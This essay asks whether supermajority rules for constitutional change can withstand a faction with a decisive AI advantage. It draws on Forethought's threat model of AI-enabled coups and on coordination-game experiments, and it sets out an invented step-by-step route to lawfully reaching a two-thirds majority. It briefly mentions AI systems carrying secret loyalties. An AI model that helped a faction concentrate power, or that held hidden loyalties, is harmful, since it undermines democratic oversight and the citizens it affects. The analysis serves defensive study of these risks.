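# Can supermajority rules for constitutional change hold against a faction with a decisive AI advantage?

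## What supermajority rules require and what a decisive AI advantage means

A constitution sets out how a state makes laws, how it chooses its rulers and what those rulers may not do. Most constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. An ordinary law usually passes when more legislators vote for it than against it, while an amendment usually needs a supermajority, a stated share of votes above one half, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. The common justification is that a government with a narrow lead should not be able to rewrite the rules under which it might lose the next election.

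That justification assumes that a group trying to change the constitution in its own favour will rarely find so many votes. Artificial intelligence could make this assumption unreliable. A group with far better AI than its rivals might use it to persuade voters, run campaigns, put economic pressure on people who hold votes, or build alliances, and might win over two-thirds of a parliament without breaking any procedural rule. Nobody has yet seen this happen. Whether a threshold would still protect a constitution against such a group depends on exactly what the rules require and how large the group's advantage is.

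### How an amendment passes

A constitutional amendment goes through up to four steps. First, someone with the right to propose amendments introduces it. Then a legislature votes on it, often with each of two chambers voting separately. In many countries, another body or the electorate must then approve it, which is called ratification. Finally, a head of state usually signs and publishes the text, often with no right to refuse.

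A two-thirds vote is the most common requirement for constitutional change, but some countries don't rely on a supermajority. Ireland sends each amendment to a referendum, where a bare majority of those voting decides. Sweden's parliament passes an amendment twice by simple majority, with an election in between. Australia requires a majority of voters nationally and in at least four of its six states. The four countries below show how much the rules around a two-thirds vote can vary.

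| Country | Who may propose | Vote needed | Ratification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Congress, or a convention that Congress calls when 34 of 50 state legislatures apply for one | Two-thirds of each house of Congress (Article V sets no share for a convention) | Legislatures or conventions in 38 of 50 states |
| Germany | The federal government, the Bundesrat, or members of the Bundestag | Two-thirds of all Bundestag members and two-thirds of Bundesrat votes | None |
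| India | Members of either house of Parliament, by introducing a bill | In each house, a majority of all members and two-thirds of those present and voting | At least half of the state legislatures, for listed subjects only |
| Hungary | The president, the government, a parliamentary committee or any member | Two-thirds of all members of the single chamber | None |

The American rule is Article V, which Justia reprints in *Article V of the U.S. Constitution. Mode of Amendment*. Congress has proposed every amendment so far, and the convention route has never been used. Annenberg Classroom's *Article V* gives the required numbers as 67 senators and 290 representatives to propose an amendment, and 38 states to ratify it. The congressional figures are two-thirds of the full membership, but fewer votes can be enough, because the Supreme Court held in 1920 that only two-thirds of the members present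 are needed if there is a quorum.

Germany has no separate ratification, but its second chamber does some of the same work. The Bundesrat consists of delegates from the governments of the sixteen Länder, the federal states, so a party that sweeps a national election does not thereby control it. Article 79 of the Basic Law, in the English translation on Legislationline, also requires that an amending law expressly change the constitution's text. The drafters had the Weimar Republic in mind. Lawyers there had accepted that any law with large enough majorities could depart from the constitution while leaving its wording untouched. (Article 79 also puts a few principles beyond the reach of any majority.)

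India's Parliament can amend the constitution alone on most subjects. Under Article 368, as printed in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Amendment of the Constitution*, it must involve the state legislatures when an amendment affects matters such as the election of the president, the higher courts, the division of powers between the centre and the states, or the states' representation in Parliament. The list also includes Article 368 itself, so Parliament cannot remove the states from the procedure without asking them.

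Hungary has the shortest amendment route of the four. Under Article S of *The Fundamental Law of Hungary*, as published by Hungary's Ministry of Justice (2025), two-thirds of one chamber can amend the constitution without the agreement of any region, second house or electorate. The same two-thirds can rewrite Article S. The president has five days to sign an amendment and may refer it to the Constitutional Court only over procedural faults. In July 2026, the Tisza party of Prime Minister Péter Magyar, which had won a two-thirds majority in April, passed an amendment aimed at removing President Tamás Sulyok, who had taken office under the previous prime minister, Viktor Orbán. The vote was 139 to 6, as Spike reported in *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal*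 (2026), the new text allows the removal of a president who refuses to promulgate a constitutional amendment.

The Hungarian rule may be about to change. In December 2026 the government opened a draft law on preparing a new constitution to public comment (Molnár 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). A forty-member body would assist the government. The governing party would nominate ten members, the opposition groups in parliament would nominate six, and the other places would go to nominees of parties without seats, civil organisations, legal bodies and academics. Magyar also expects a referendum. Article S, as it stood at the start of 2025, requires neither the body nor the referendum. The current majority is proposing to add them although it could have acted alone, and under that version of the article a later majority of the same size could leave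 them out.

### What the count leaves out

Meeting a supermajority threshold depends only on how many members vote yes, not on how they won their seats or why they voted that way. Hungary is again the clearest example. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) compares two elections there. In 2022 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 67.8 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote. In 2026 Tisza won 70 percent of the seats with the same share of the vote. Both parties cleared the two-thirds line in parliament without the support of two-thirds of voters. Article S treats these majorities the same as one elected by two-thirds of voters.

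Other laws govern how people obtain votes, including those against bribing legislators and stuffing ballot boxes. But these laws depend on prosecutors, judges and election officials to enforce them, and much of what a faction might do with AI would not break them. Better-targeted campaigning, for example, is legal almost everywhere. The majority that amends the constitution can usually amend election law too. Molnár reported that Magyar has said the electoral and party-finance laws will have to change during the Hungarian process, and that he expects the next election to follow the new rules. A constitutional court might not look beyond the vote count either. Hungary's declined to review the substance of the 2026 amendments, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

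Two-thirds rules also differ in which members they count. Hungary counts all members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. When Fidesz and its ally stayed away from the July vote, their absence did not change the number of yes votes the amendment needed. India's second test counts only members present and voting, so the yes votes must be at least double the no votes.

If 120 members of a 199-seat chamber, the size of Hungary's, favour an amendment and 79 oppose it, the Hungarian rule requires supporters to win over 13 opponents to reach 133 votes. Under the Indian rule, they could either win over 13 opponents or have 19 stay away. With 19 absent, the vote would be 120 to 60, which is two-thirds of those voting, and 120 is also more than half of the full membership. An absence is probably easier to obtain than a public change of side. If so, the Indian rule gives a faction that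 can use money or threats another way to pass an amendment, although amendments on the listed subjects would still need ratification by the states.

### The same rule seen from the other side

A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal stops an amendment. Its size follows from the amendment threshold, so it is not an additional safeguard. If a chamber has *n* members and an amendment needs *k* votes, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it. In the chamber of 199, where an amendment needs 133 votes, any 67 members can block it.

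If the threshold rises to three-quarters, supporters need 150 votes, 17 more than before, and opponents need only 50 to block a change, 17 fewer than before. Under a unanimity rule, a single member can block any change.

Where several bodies must approve an amendment, opponents need a blocking minority in only one of them. In Germany, 211 of the 630 members of the Bundestag can stop an amendment, and so can 24 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat. In the United States, 34 senators or 146 representatives can stop one if every member of their chamber votes, and so can thirteen states by not ratifying it.

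A blocking minority works only while its members keep refusing. The faction in the example needs to win over only the 13 most easily moved of its 79 opponents, however firmly the other 66 refuse. The threshold also protects clauses regardless of their content. Sixty-seven members can stop a would-be autocrat from changing a free press clause, or stop a later government from changing an autocrat's own clauses. Much of the disagreement about thresholds comes down to which of these two situations people expect to be in.

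### Three grades of AI advantage

A faction is any group, such as a party, a government, a company or an alliance of these, that acts together to change the constitution in its own favour. It has a decisive AI advantage in a given contest when the AI it controls is so much better or more plentiful than that of all its rivals that they cannot match its effects. The definition is tied to a given contest because a lead that settles a national election might do little to sway a chamber of regional delegates, most of whom took office at other times and answer to other voters.

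No recorded constitutional vote has involved an advantage of this kind, so the three grades below classify conjectures rather than actual cases.

**A campaign edge that rivals can narrow.** The faction tests more messages than its opponents, writes better ones and knows which doors to knock on. Its rivals can buy similar tools, copy the methods or hire away the staff, and by the next election the gap is smaller. Whether such an edge is ever decisive depends on how long it lasts compared with the amendment procedure. Hungary's rule allows five days for the speaker's signature and five more for the president's. The fastest American ratification, of the 1971 amendment lowering the voting age to eighteen, took about a hundred days, and most have taken much longer. A three-month lead would therefore outlast Hungary's formal steps but not even the fastest American ratification. Parliamentary terms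 complicate the comparison, since an edge that lasts one campaign can win seats held for four years.

A decisive advantage could mean **dominance in politics and the economy**, where rivals cannot catch up between one election and the next, perhaps because they depend on the faction for the AI they use. Employers, newspapers, regional governments and even opposition parties may rely on systems that the faction controls and could withdraw or reprice. Votes still decide what the law is, and soldiers, police officers, judges and civil servants still act on the result, including when the faction loses.

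A faction has **dominance in physical force** when machines under its control can do enough of the work of soldiers and police that it can impose its will without their cooperation. A voting rule alone cannot bind such a faction. Today, a failed amendment stays failed because the many people whose obedience a government needs treat it as failed, and because rulers who ignored the result would risk losing that obedience. Political scientists call a constitution self-enforcing when those with the power to break it find it in their interest to obey. A faction that doesn't need other people's obedience may no longer have that interest. It might still hold votes, out of habit or for appearances, but it could choose whether to respect a defeat.

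Whether thresholds can hold therefore matters most while the faction's advantage lies in campaigning or in politics and the economy. But such an advantage could lead to physical dominance. A faction that already dominated the economy might seek an amendment giving it sole command of the army and police, or abolishing the bodies that oversee them. That vote could be the last one a minority was able to block. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to care about thresholds even for someone who thinks they are useless once a faction controls the army and police.

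### Four channels and four positions

A faction has to turn its AI advantage into votes that other people cast, because neither AI nor companies vote in a parliament. It can do so through four channels, which the example of the 199-seat chamber helps to tell apart. The faction there has 120 seats and is 13 short of a supermajority.

*Persuasion* changes what voters want. This affects a referendum directly, but it affects a parliamentary vote only after an election, in which the faction hopes the shift in opinion will win it 13 more seats.

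*Electoral organisation* wins the faction more seats without changing voters' opinions. The faction picks better candidates, gets its supporters to the polls and concentrates on districts where a few hundred votes decide the result. Where the electoral system gives the winner many extra seats, as Hungary's does, this can matter as much as persuasion.

*Economic leverage* works on people who already hold votes. A legislator's district may depend on the faction's investment, or a state government may run its hospitals on the faction's software. The faction can apply pressure illegally through bribes, or through its choice of where to build the next data centre, which is generally legal.

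*Coalition coordination* means finding a bargain that 13 more members will accept. They may belong to three small parties that want different things. A faction with better AI could search far more packages of concessions than human negotiators can, and could estimate which opponents would switch sides for the smallest concessions. The opponents must also coordinate, because 67 of them must keep refusing while the faction makes offers to each one separately.

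People who accept all of this can still disagree about what a supermajority threshold is worth. They take four main positions, some of which are compatible with one another.

1. A faction with decisive AI could gather the required votes lawfully, so a threshold would delay it without stopping it.
2. Thresholds hold as long as power and AI are widely spread, because opponents with comparable tools can keep a blocking minority together.
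3. Higher thresholds mainly protect whoever has already captured the state, because later majorities then lack the votes to undo what the captors wrote into the constitution.
4. Protection comes from needing the consent of several bodies chosen in different ways, and the exact share of votes within each body matters less.

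## The case that a faction with decisive AI could meet the thresholds lawfully

The pessimistic position starts from a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research institute that works on AI strategy. Most of the report is about force: machines take over the work of soldiers, and somebody gains control of the machines. A shorter part covers backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on their own power. Davidson and his colleagues argue that exclusive access to a huge and skilled AI workforce would make a leader much better at this. Such a leader could win elections with strong majorities, form useful alliances, exploit legal loopholes and take checks apart while keeping an innocent explanation for each step. (They also worry about AI systems with secret loyalties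 to one person, which would endanger institutions of every kind.)

They don't say how large the majorities would be. In most countries, a party that wins an election by ten points has done very well, but it may still be far short of two-thirds of the seats. Their account needs a further argument, with six premises, to show that a faction could reach a supermajority.

1. AI can do the work that wins political contests, such as persuading voters, planning campaigns, analysing law and finding bargains, better than the best people and in far greater quantity.
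2. One faction can have such AI while its rivals do not, for at least one election and the amendment procedure that follows.
3. This work produces enough votes, first at the election and then among members of parliament who belong to other parties.
4. The faction can do enough of it within the law.
5. The amendment rule counts votes and ignores how the faction came by them.
6. A faction that meets the threshold can change the threshold.

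If all six premises hold, a faction with decisive AI can amend the constitution without breaking the law, and it needs to succeed only once. One premise, that votes count regardless of their origin, already holds under Article S of Hungary's constitution. The other five need more defence.

### How well the premises stand up

Davidson and his colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and persuasion. They estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or even billions of copies, each doing a month's or a year's thinking in a day. That would be vastly more labour than any campaign has ever had.

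AI may become good at persuasion before it becomes good at political strategy. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalled an experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI-written comments ranked near the top of human ones for persuasiveness. He expects planning to be harder to train, because a model sees plenty of conversations in which someone changes their mind but seldom sees a political plan carried out and what resulted. If he's right, a faction would become good at winning elections before it became good at building coalitions, and the last few votes in parliament would be the hardest to get.

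That one faction would have exclusive access is also a forecast. The Forethought authors expect fewer and fewer organisations to be able to afford the largest training runs. They think a company whose AI does its research could increase its lead over competitors, and that a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons. Such a merger, they think, could produce a lead of many years, longer than most parliamentary terms. Even without a merger, developers use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, which could cover a whole election campaign.

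A faction that sells AI to its rivals might keep its lead by making it hard for them to switch to another supplier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that private firms already make decisions of constitutional consequence. It also objects that people can't move the history they build up with one AI system to a competitor. A ministry or an opposition party could plausibly be equally stuck, but that is a guess, because the objection concerns individual users.

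A faction already in government would have other advantages. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, start from the hypothesis that, without countermeasures, AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of the legislature and the courts. One reason is that data centres and models are easier to bring under one command than the skills of millions of people. Another is that an executive can act as a unit, while a legislature consists of hundreds of people who disagree. They concede that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. If their hypothesis is right, AI will weaken the legislature, where a blocking minority sits.

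Much of what the faction would need to do would be legal, at least in the United States. The First Amendment protects other people's speech from the government but does not limit the government's own, as Rozenshtein points out in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), and no existing case caps how much the government may say or how finely it may tailor the message. Until now, the cost of staff has limited both. Staff shortages have also forced agencies to leave most minor violations alone, but AI could find all of them. A faction in office might then enforce every rule against the businesses in a wavering legislator's district and ease off once the legislator agreed to support it. A court might well call that an abuse, but a challenger would have to prove the motive.

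Volume can also wear down the people responsible for checking submissions. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives the example of a million coherent submissions that each comply with the rules but together overwhelm the agency that has to read them. An election commission's complaints desk would be an obvious target.

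Safeguards inside the AI may not catch a faction that campaigns lawfully for an amendment. Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law, but such a campaign breaks no law. Forethought also notes that there is no sharp line between some preparation for a takeover and legal activity such as lobbying, and that a pattern may show up only over many sessions. Its proposal that government AI should not serve partisan interests would help against a faction in office, but it wouldn't cover AI that a party or company pays for itself.

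The weakest premise is that all this work would produce enough votes. An appendix to the Forethought report concedes that the size of AI's political advantage is unclear. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, told Gultasli in *Prof. Allen* that people are already coming to see personalised online content as unreliable and will rely instead on people they know. If that happens, even if a faction sent every voter a perfect message, few might believe it. The faction could still work through supporters who talk to their friends, but it would need a great many of them. A later section covers the relevant experiments on AI persuasion.

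### An invented example

The country below does not exist, and the numbers illustrate a route without predicting that anyone could follow it.

Suppose a country has a single-chamber parliament of 200 seats, and a constitutional amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 134. Voters fill 100 seats from party lists in proportion to the national vote, and the other 100 go to the candidate who comes first in each district. The faction is a party with 45 percent of the vote. That gives it 45 list seats and, because its opponents are divided, 50 district seats. It therefore starts with 95 seats and needs 39 more.

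The first method is *persuasion*. The party's AI writes and tests messages for every type of voter, and three in every hundred voters switch to the party from its rivals. With 48 percent of the vote, the party would win 48 list seats and 57 districts.

*Electoral organisation* adds to this at the same election. The AI identifies supporters who usually stay at home, and the party gets one of them to the polls for every twelve supporters who would have voted anyway. This raises its share to 50 percent. The party puts most of the effort into close districts and wins 70 of them. It now has 120 seats with half the vote, a smaller seat bonus than Tisza received in Hungary in 2026.

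The party then uses *economic leverage* on sitting members. Six opposition members represent towns that badly want a data centre. The party, which decides where the data centres go, chooses those towns, and the six announce that they now support the amendment.

The faction could win the remaining votes through *coalition coordination*. For example, a regional party with eight seats might care about a language law and a railway line. The AI could search thousands of possible packages and find one that all eight members would accept and that requires the faction to give up little.

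| After this step | Share of the vote | Votes for the amendment | Still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 45% | 95 | 39 |
| Persuasion | 48% | 105 | 29 |
| Electoral organisation | 50% | 120 | 14 |
| Economic leverage | 50% | 126 | 8 |
| Coalition coordination | 50% | 134 | 0 |

No single step is extraordinary, and the party never has the support of more than half the voters. The steps can also partly replace one another. If persuasion had failed completely, the same turnout drive would have taken the party from 45 to 47 percent. It would then have needed at least 17 votes from sitting members instead of 14, and more if it lost some of the close districts. That might still have been possible, so stopping the faction on one channel may not be enough to stop the amendment.

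But the total is exactly 134, so any one supporter who backs out can stop it, and a sensible opposition would concentrate on finding one. The example also depends on the opposition doing nothing effective in return. If the opposition had raised its own turnout in the same proportion, the party would have been back at 48 percent. Most of the result comes from ruling out that response, which the assumption of a decisive advantage does.

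### Why one success may be enough

Suppose the party's first amendment lowers the threshold for later amendments from two-thirds of all members to a majority of all members. From then on it needs 101 votes to amend the constitution, and it has 120 of its own. It can fill the courts, redraw the districts or lengthen the parliamentary term without the votes of the six members with data centres or the eight from the regional party.

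El Salvador's legislature changed its amendment rule in a similar way in 2025, without decisive AI. In January it used the old procedure, which required the approval of two successive legislatures, to let three-quarters of a single legislature amend the constitution. In July the same legislature took one day to abolish the limit on presidential re-election.

A faction that can try repeatedly doesn't need good odds on any one attempt. If its chance of meeting the threshold in a given parliament is *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in *n* parliaments is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 10 percent chance each time gives it about a 41 percent chance over five parliaments, and a 20 percent chance gives it about 67 percent. The attempts would not be fully independent, since rivals would learn from the first one and the faction's lead might grow or shrink, but the defenders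 would still have to win every time. Success could also make the faction's position more secure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, people who gain power through AI will probably try to entrench themselves and could use the same AI to do it.

The allies in the example have reason to anticipate this. A regional party that understands that its first vote for the faction will be the last one that matters should either refuse or demand everything in advance. The faction would therefore want to hide the threshold change in a long and popular package, or build the railway first. A constitution can also make its amendment rule harder to change than most of its text. India's constitution does this, but Hungary's does not.

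### Why would so strong a faction bother with the law?

A faction that can outmanoeuvre every rival might seem to have no use for a parliamentary vote. Forethought's scenario supports this view. In it, a head of state wins landslide elections with the help of exclusive AI, then turns to unlawful means. He stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature.

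Most factions with decisive AI would still need other people's help. Davidson told AXRP that leaders who dismantle a democracy depend on many helpers and have to give them a justification they can support. He thinks even a president with an army of loyal robots would avoid showing more force than necessary, because it would still be useful for people to see the president's leadership as legitimate. A faction without robots has a much stronger reason to care about being seen as legitimate.

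A lawful vote also helps people predict what others will do. Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as attempts to convince soldiers that other soldiers have already accepted the new rulers. Plotters capture radio stations to do this, and some plotters fail. A published result of 134 votes to 66 might be as convincing, without the risk of a failed coup. Each judge, officer and tax official would expect the others to treat the new text as law, and would have little to gain by being the first to refuse. But they might stop the faction by refusing together, and the case that thresholds can hold when power is widely spread relies on that possibility.

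A faction might also avoid the amendment procedure because existing law already gives it most of what it wants. Rozenshtein describes a president who never wins a two-thirds vote but uses AI to get more out of powers the office already has: emergency powers, law enforcement, government messaging and secret national security systems. An AI trained on the president's stated preferences could also check the work of officials throughout the executive branch. Rozenshtein considers constitutional amendments unrealistic in today's United States, where the last one dates from 1992. Hadshar told Qureshi in December 2025 that gradual changes of this sort may matter as much as deliberate attempts to seize power.

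This worsens the outlook for constitutions, but it doesn't help show that a faction could meet a threshold. A threshold would still matter for anything ordinary powers can't change, such as a term limit written into the constitution.

### Does the argument assume what it needs to prove?

The argument assumes its conclusion if it defines a decisive AI advantage as one that lets the faction win two-thirds of the votes.

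The pessimist can avoid this by describing the advantage in terms of what the AI can do, as the Forethought paper does when it describes systems that surpass top human experts. Whether such systems could win two-thirds of a parliament then depends on voters and legislators, and the answer could be no. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child, because the game ends in a draw when both sides avoid mistakes. Politics leaves much more room for skill, but perhaps not enough, since more than a third of the members might want nothing the faction can offer and represent voters whom no message would persuade.

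*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction fail. The pessimist's explanation is that nobody corrects the problem before the vote because a turnout drive, a new data centre and a deal over a railway all look like ordinary politics, and that after the vote the faction controls the rules by which anyone might correct it. The pre-vote explanation is weaker, because opposition parties study their rivals closely and a government 14 votes short of rewriting the constitution attracts attention. The faction would therefore have to succeed under scrutiny.

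Davidson also told AXRP that a coup through exclusive access alone, without loyal AI spread through the army and government, is "a lot less clear". He thinks the obvious use for superior strategic advice would be to get such systems installed. Winning a constitutional vote is a smaller task than a coup, so his doubt doesn't fully apply. But the vote depends on the kind of AI he is least sure about, because that AI has to keep 134 people with different interests on the same side until they have all voted.

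## The case that thresholds hold while power and AI are widely spread

The faction in the invented parliament needed 134 votes. Suppose it had won only 130 and announced that the amendment had passed anyway. If most judges, officers and taxpayers refused to comply, the faction would end up worse off than before the vote. On this view, a threshold holds because a faction that expects such resistance won't try to override it.

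The best-known model of this idea is in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), by the Stanford political scientist Barry Weingast. He treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem. In the model, officials respect limits on their power if they expect citizens to act together against a breach, despite their many other differences.

### The game

A ruler faces two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can respect the rights of both groups, take from both, or take from one and give the other a share. Each group then decides whether to challenge the ruler. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join, and each group that challenges loses 1 unit of payoff whether or not the challenge succeeds.

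The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui gave the game the payoffs below so that people could play it in a laboratory (*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, 2012). When the ruler takes from a group, the group loses 6 but the ruler gains only 3, because half of what the ruler takes is wasted. Each cell gives the payoffs of the ruler, A and B, in that order.

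| Ruler's move | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respects both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A, shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from B, shares with A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler takes from A and shares with B. B gets 9 by doing nothing and 7 by joining a successful challenge, so B does nothing. A expects this, and challenging alone would fail and leave A with 1 instead of 2, so A does nothing either. The ruler gets 8, more than the 6 it would get by respecting both groups. The three players together get 19 instead of a possible 22, but B could have prevented the loss only by giving up its own gain.

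Taking from both groups is riskier for the ruler, because the groups would get 7 each instead of 2 if they challenged together. But each group wants to challenge only if the other will, so the ruler may still succeed if the groups don't trust each other.

The groups can do better if they play the game over and over. In Weingast's solution, each group challenges every transgression, including one that benefits it, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever lets a transgression pass, cooperation ends for good and the ruler takes from both in every later round. B then has to compare two futures. Acquiescing brings 9 now and 2 in each later round, while challenging brings 7 now and 8 in each later round. If B values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff today, challenging is better when

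7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) > 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ > 1/4. B doesn't have to care about A, or even be especially patient. A ruler who expects B to reason this way gets 6 by respecting both groups and 0 by taking from either, and so leaves them alone.

B has to know what counts as a transgression. In the game this is obvious, but in a real country B may honestly believe that A deserved its treatment. A written constitution can give both groups the same line to defend, and a vote count is about as clear as such a line can be. People who disagree about whether a press law goes too far can still agree that 130 votes is less than 134.

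That clarity doesn't help when the faction gets its 134 votes lawfully, because then there is no breach to resist. But the same game also describes the bargaining before the vote. Suppose the faction has 120 seats and its opponents are two parties, A and B, with 40 seats each. The faction can pass its amendment with the help of either party, so the amendment fails only if both refuse. The faction will offer B something at A's expense, and B's best reason to refuse is that the faction would target B next.

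### What happened when students played it

Cason and Mui analysed the choices of 522 students at an American and an Australian university, who played for money and saw only neutral labels. When players met new partners every round and couldn't communicate, rulers transgressed 92.5 percent of the time, nearly always by setting one group against the other. Keeping the same three people together for 50 rounds lowered the rate to 67.4 percent. It fell to 44.3 percent when the two groups could also privately tell each other whether they meant to challenge the ruler.

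The message from B, the group that stood to gain from the transgression, mattered most. The two groups almost never resisted together unless B had said it would resist. When both groups said they would resist, both did so between 48 and 70 percent of the time, depending on how the experimenters matched the players.

Repetition helped the rulers too, because they remembered who had resisted. In nine of the eight-round games that the ruler went on to dominate, only the favoured group resisted at the start. The ruler made that group the next victim in eight of them. When Cason and Mui shuffled the labels each round so that rulers couldn't tell who had resisted, resistance by the favoured group rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent, and successful joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

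Free-form messages also raised successful joint resistance from 15 to 58 percent (Cason and Mui, 2015, *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*). The participants were individual students, while parties are groups, but the rates of resistance and transgression were the same when a group made each decision (Cason and Mui, 2015, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*).

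These students risked a few dollars, so the percentages are weak evidence of what legislators or generals would do. The more useful finding is that resistance grew when the groups could talk privately and when the ruler couldn't single out whoever had resisted. A faction could use AI to undermine both conditions, by reading messages on a scale that no secret police could manage and by working out who was about to switch sides. Cason and Mui point out that leaders have a reason to make their subordinates' conversations visible. In parliament the faction might not need to spy, since many amendment votes are public.

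### Constitutions that last

Weingast later worked with Sonia Mittal on why some constitutions survive and most do not. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises three conditions from that work. The *limit condition* requires a constitution to restrict what a government may do, so that people who lose an election have less to fear and less reason to use force. The *consensus condition* requires rules clear enough for citizens who disagree about much else to recognise a violation. The *adaptation condition* requires that the constitution can adjust to shocks, including new technology, while still meeting the other two.

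Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years. They add that a constitution lasts only if each side can penalize the other for breaking the bargain, so clear rules alone are not enough.

A decisive AI advantage would probably strain the limit condition first. If the winner of the next election might gain a permanent lead, losing becomes far more frightening, even for people who have accepted defeat many times before. The adaptation condition poses a problem for supporters of high thresholds. A country may need to amend its constitution to deal with AI, for example by restricting who may command automated police, and 67 members could block that amendment too.

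A constitution can also be stable and unjust. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) finds that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. *Institutions and Political Commitment* (Weingast, 2002), a book manuscript on the American Civil War, explains the long peace as an equilibrium that broke when the conditions supporting it changed. Weingast suggests that one of those conditions was protection for slaveholders' property in human beings. Slaveholders had to be satisfied because they could wreck the Union, while the people they enslaved had no such power. If AI took away most citizens' ability to disrupt the state, a constitution might remain stable while protecting only the few who could still break it.

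### What the next majority could do

Before trading its votes for a language law and a railway, the regional party in the hypothetical parliament should have asked what the faction could do next.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built a general model of this problem in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2008, final version 2012). In their model, today's decision also determines who will have the power to make tomorrow's. If people care enough about where the process will end, a constitution is stable when those who could change it don't prefer any other *stable* constitution. They may prefer an unstable one, but they don't adopt it because it would not last. One of their examples is an absolute ruler who would like to share some power with the middle class but refuses, because the middle class would then push on to full democracy.

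The regional party is in a similar position. The present constitution, *X*, has a two-thirds amendment rule. The deal would replace it with *Y*, which comes with the language law, the railway and a simple-majority amendment rule. Under *Y* the faction could amend the constitution alone, and it would move to *Z*, in which it governs without checks.

| | Who can change it | Faction's ranking | Regional party's ranking |
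| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *X*: two-thirds rule | Faction with its allies | Third | Second |
| *Y*: the deal and a lower threshold | Faction alone | Second | First |
| *Z*: no checks on the faction | Faction alone | First | Third |

Both the faction and the regional party prefer *Y* to *X*. But *Y* would not last, and it would lead to *Z*, which the party fears. The party should therefore refuse to move to *Y*, and *X* survives because the move needs the party's agreement.

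This requires the party to have foresight and to care more about the next twenty years than about the next election. A party that expects to lose all its seats soon might take the railway. The party also needs to notice that the package lowers the threshold. Its own AI system could help by reading every clause and working out who could amend what afterwards, which would make it much harder for the faction to hide the change.

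### Keeping one party's wishes out

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, two American law professors, argue in *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013) that supermajority rules tend to produce better constitutional provisions. An amendment that helps one party at the expense of another can win a simple majority, but it will rarely win two-thirds, because the party it hurts usually holds more than a third of the votes. The amendments that pass are therefore mostly ones both parties can accept.

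The difficulty of repeal also changes how people judge a proposal. Legislators can hope to amend an ordinary law in a few years, but a constitutional provision may last for generations. Nobody knows which party will be in power then, so legislators have some reason to choose rules that would be fair to either side. McGinnis and Rappaport acknowledge that this works only for people who have a say. Enslaved people and nearly all women had no part in the demanding process that the original American constitution went through.

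Their argument fits a country in which two or more parties expect to take turns in office. It fits less well in Hungary, where one party can win two-thirds of the seats with little more than half the vote. It also weakens as an AI advantage becomes more durable. A faction that expects to stay ahead for decades knows quite well which side a provision will favour, so uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to be fair. Its opponents still have that reason, so the filter may keep working as long as the faction needs their votes.

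### When the ruler needs fewer people

In Weingast's game, the ruler gets nothing if both groups resist. This assumes that the ruler needs them, as every ruler so far has.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) argues that leaders who need many supporters to stay in power put more effort into policies that benefit everyone, while those who need only a few reward them privately and neglect everybody else. Machines that did the work of soldiers and officials would presumably reduce the number of supporters a leader needs, though the theory is not about AI.

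An invented extension of the game gives a rough idea of how much this would matter. Suppose machines let the ruler keep a share *m* of the proceeds of a successful transgression even when both groups resist, and let *q* be the chance that both resist. Taking from both groups then brings the ruler 12(1 − *q*) + 12*mq* on average, and respecting them brings 6, so the ruler holds back only if *q* is at least 1/[2(1 − *m*)]. Taking from one group and sharing with the other brings at most 8, so deterring that requires a *q* of at least 1/[4(1 − *m*)]. Nobody has measured *m* for any government.

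| Share the ruler keeps despite united resistance | Chance of resistance that deters taking from both | Chance of resistance that deters taking from one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 75% | No chance is high enough | 100% |

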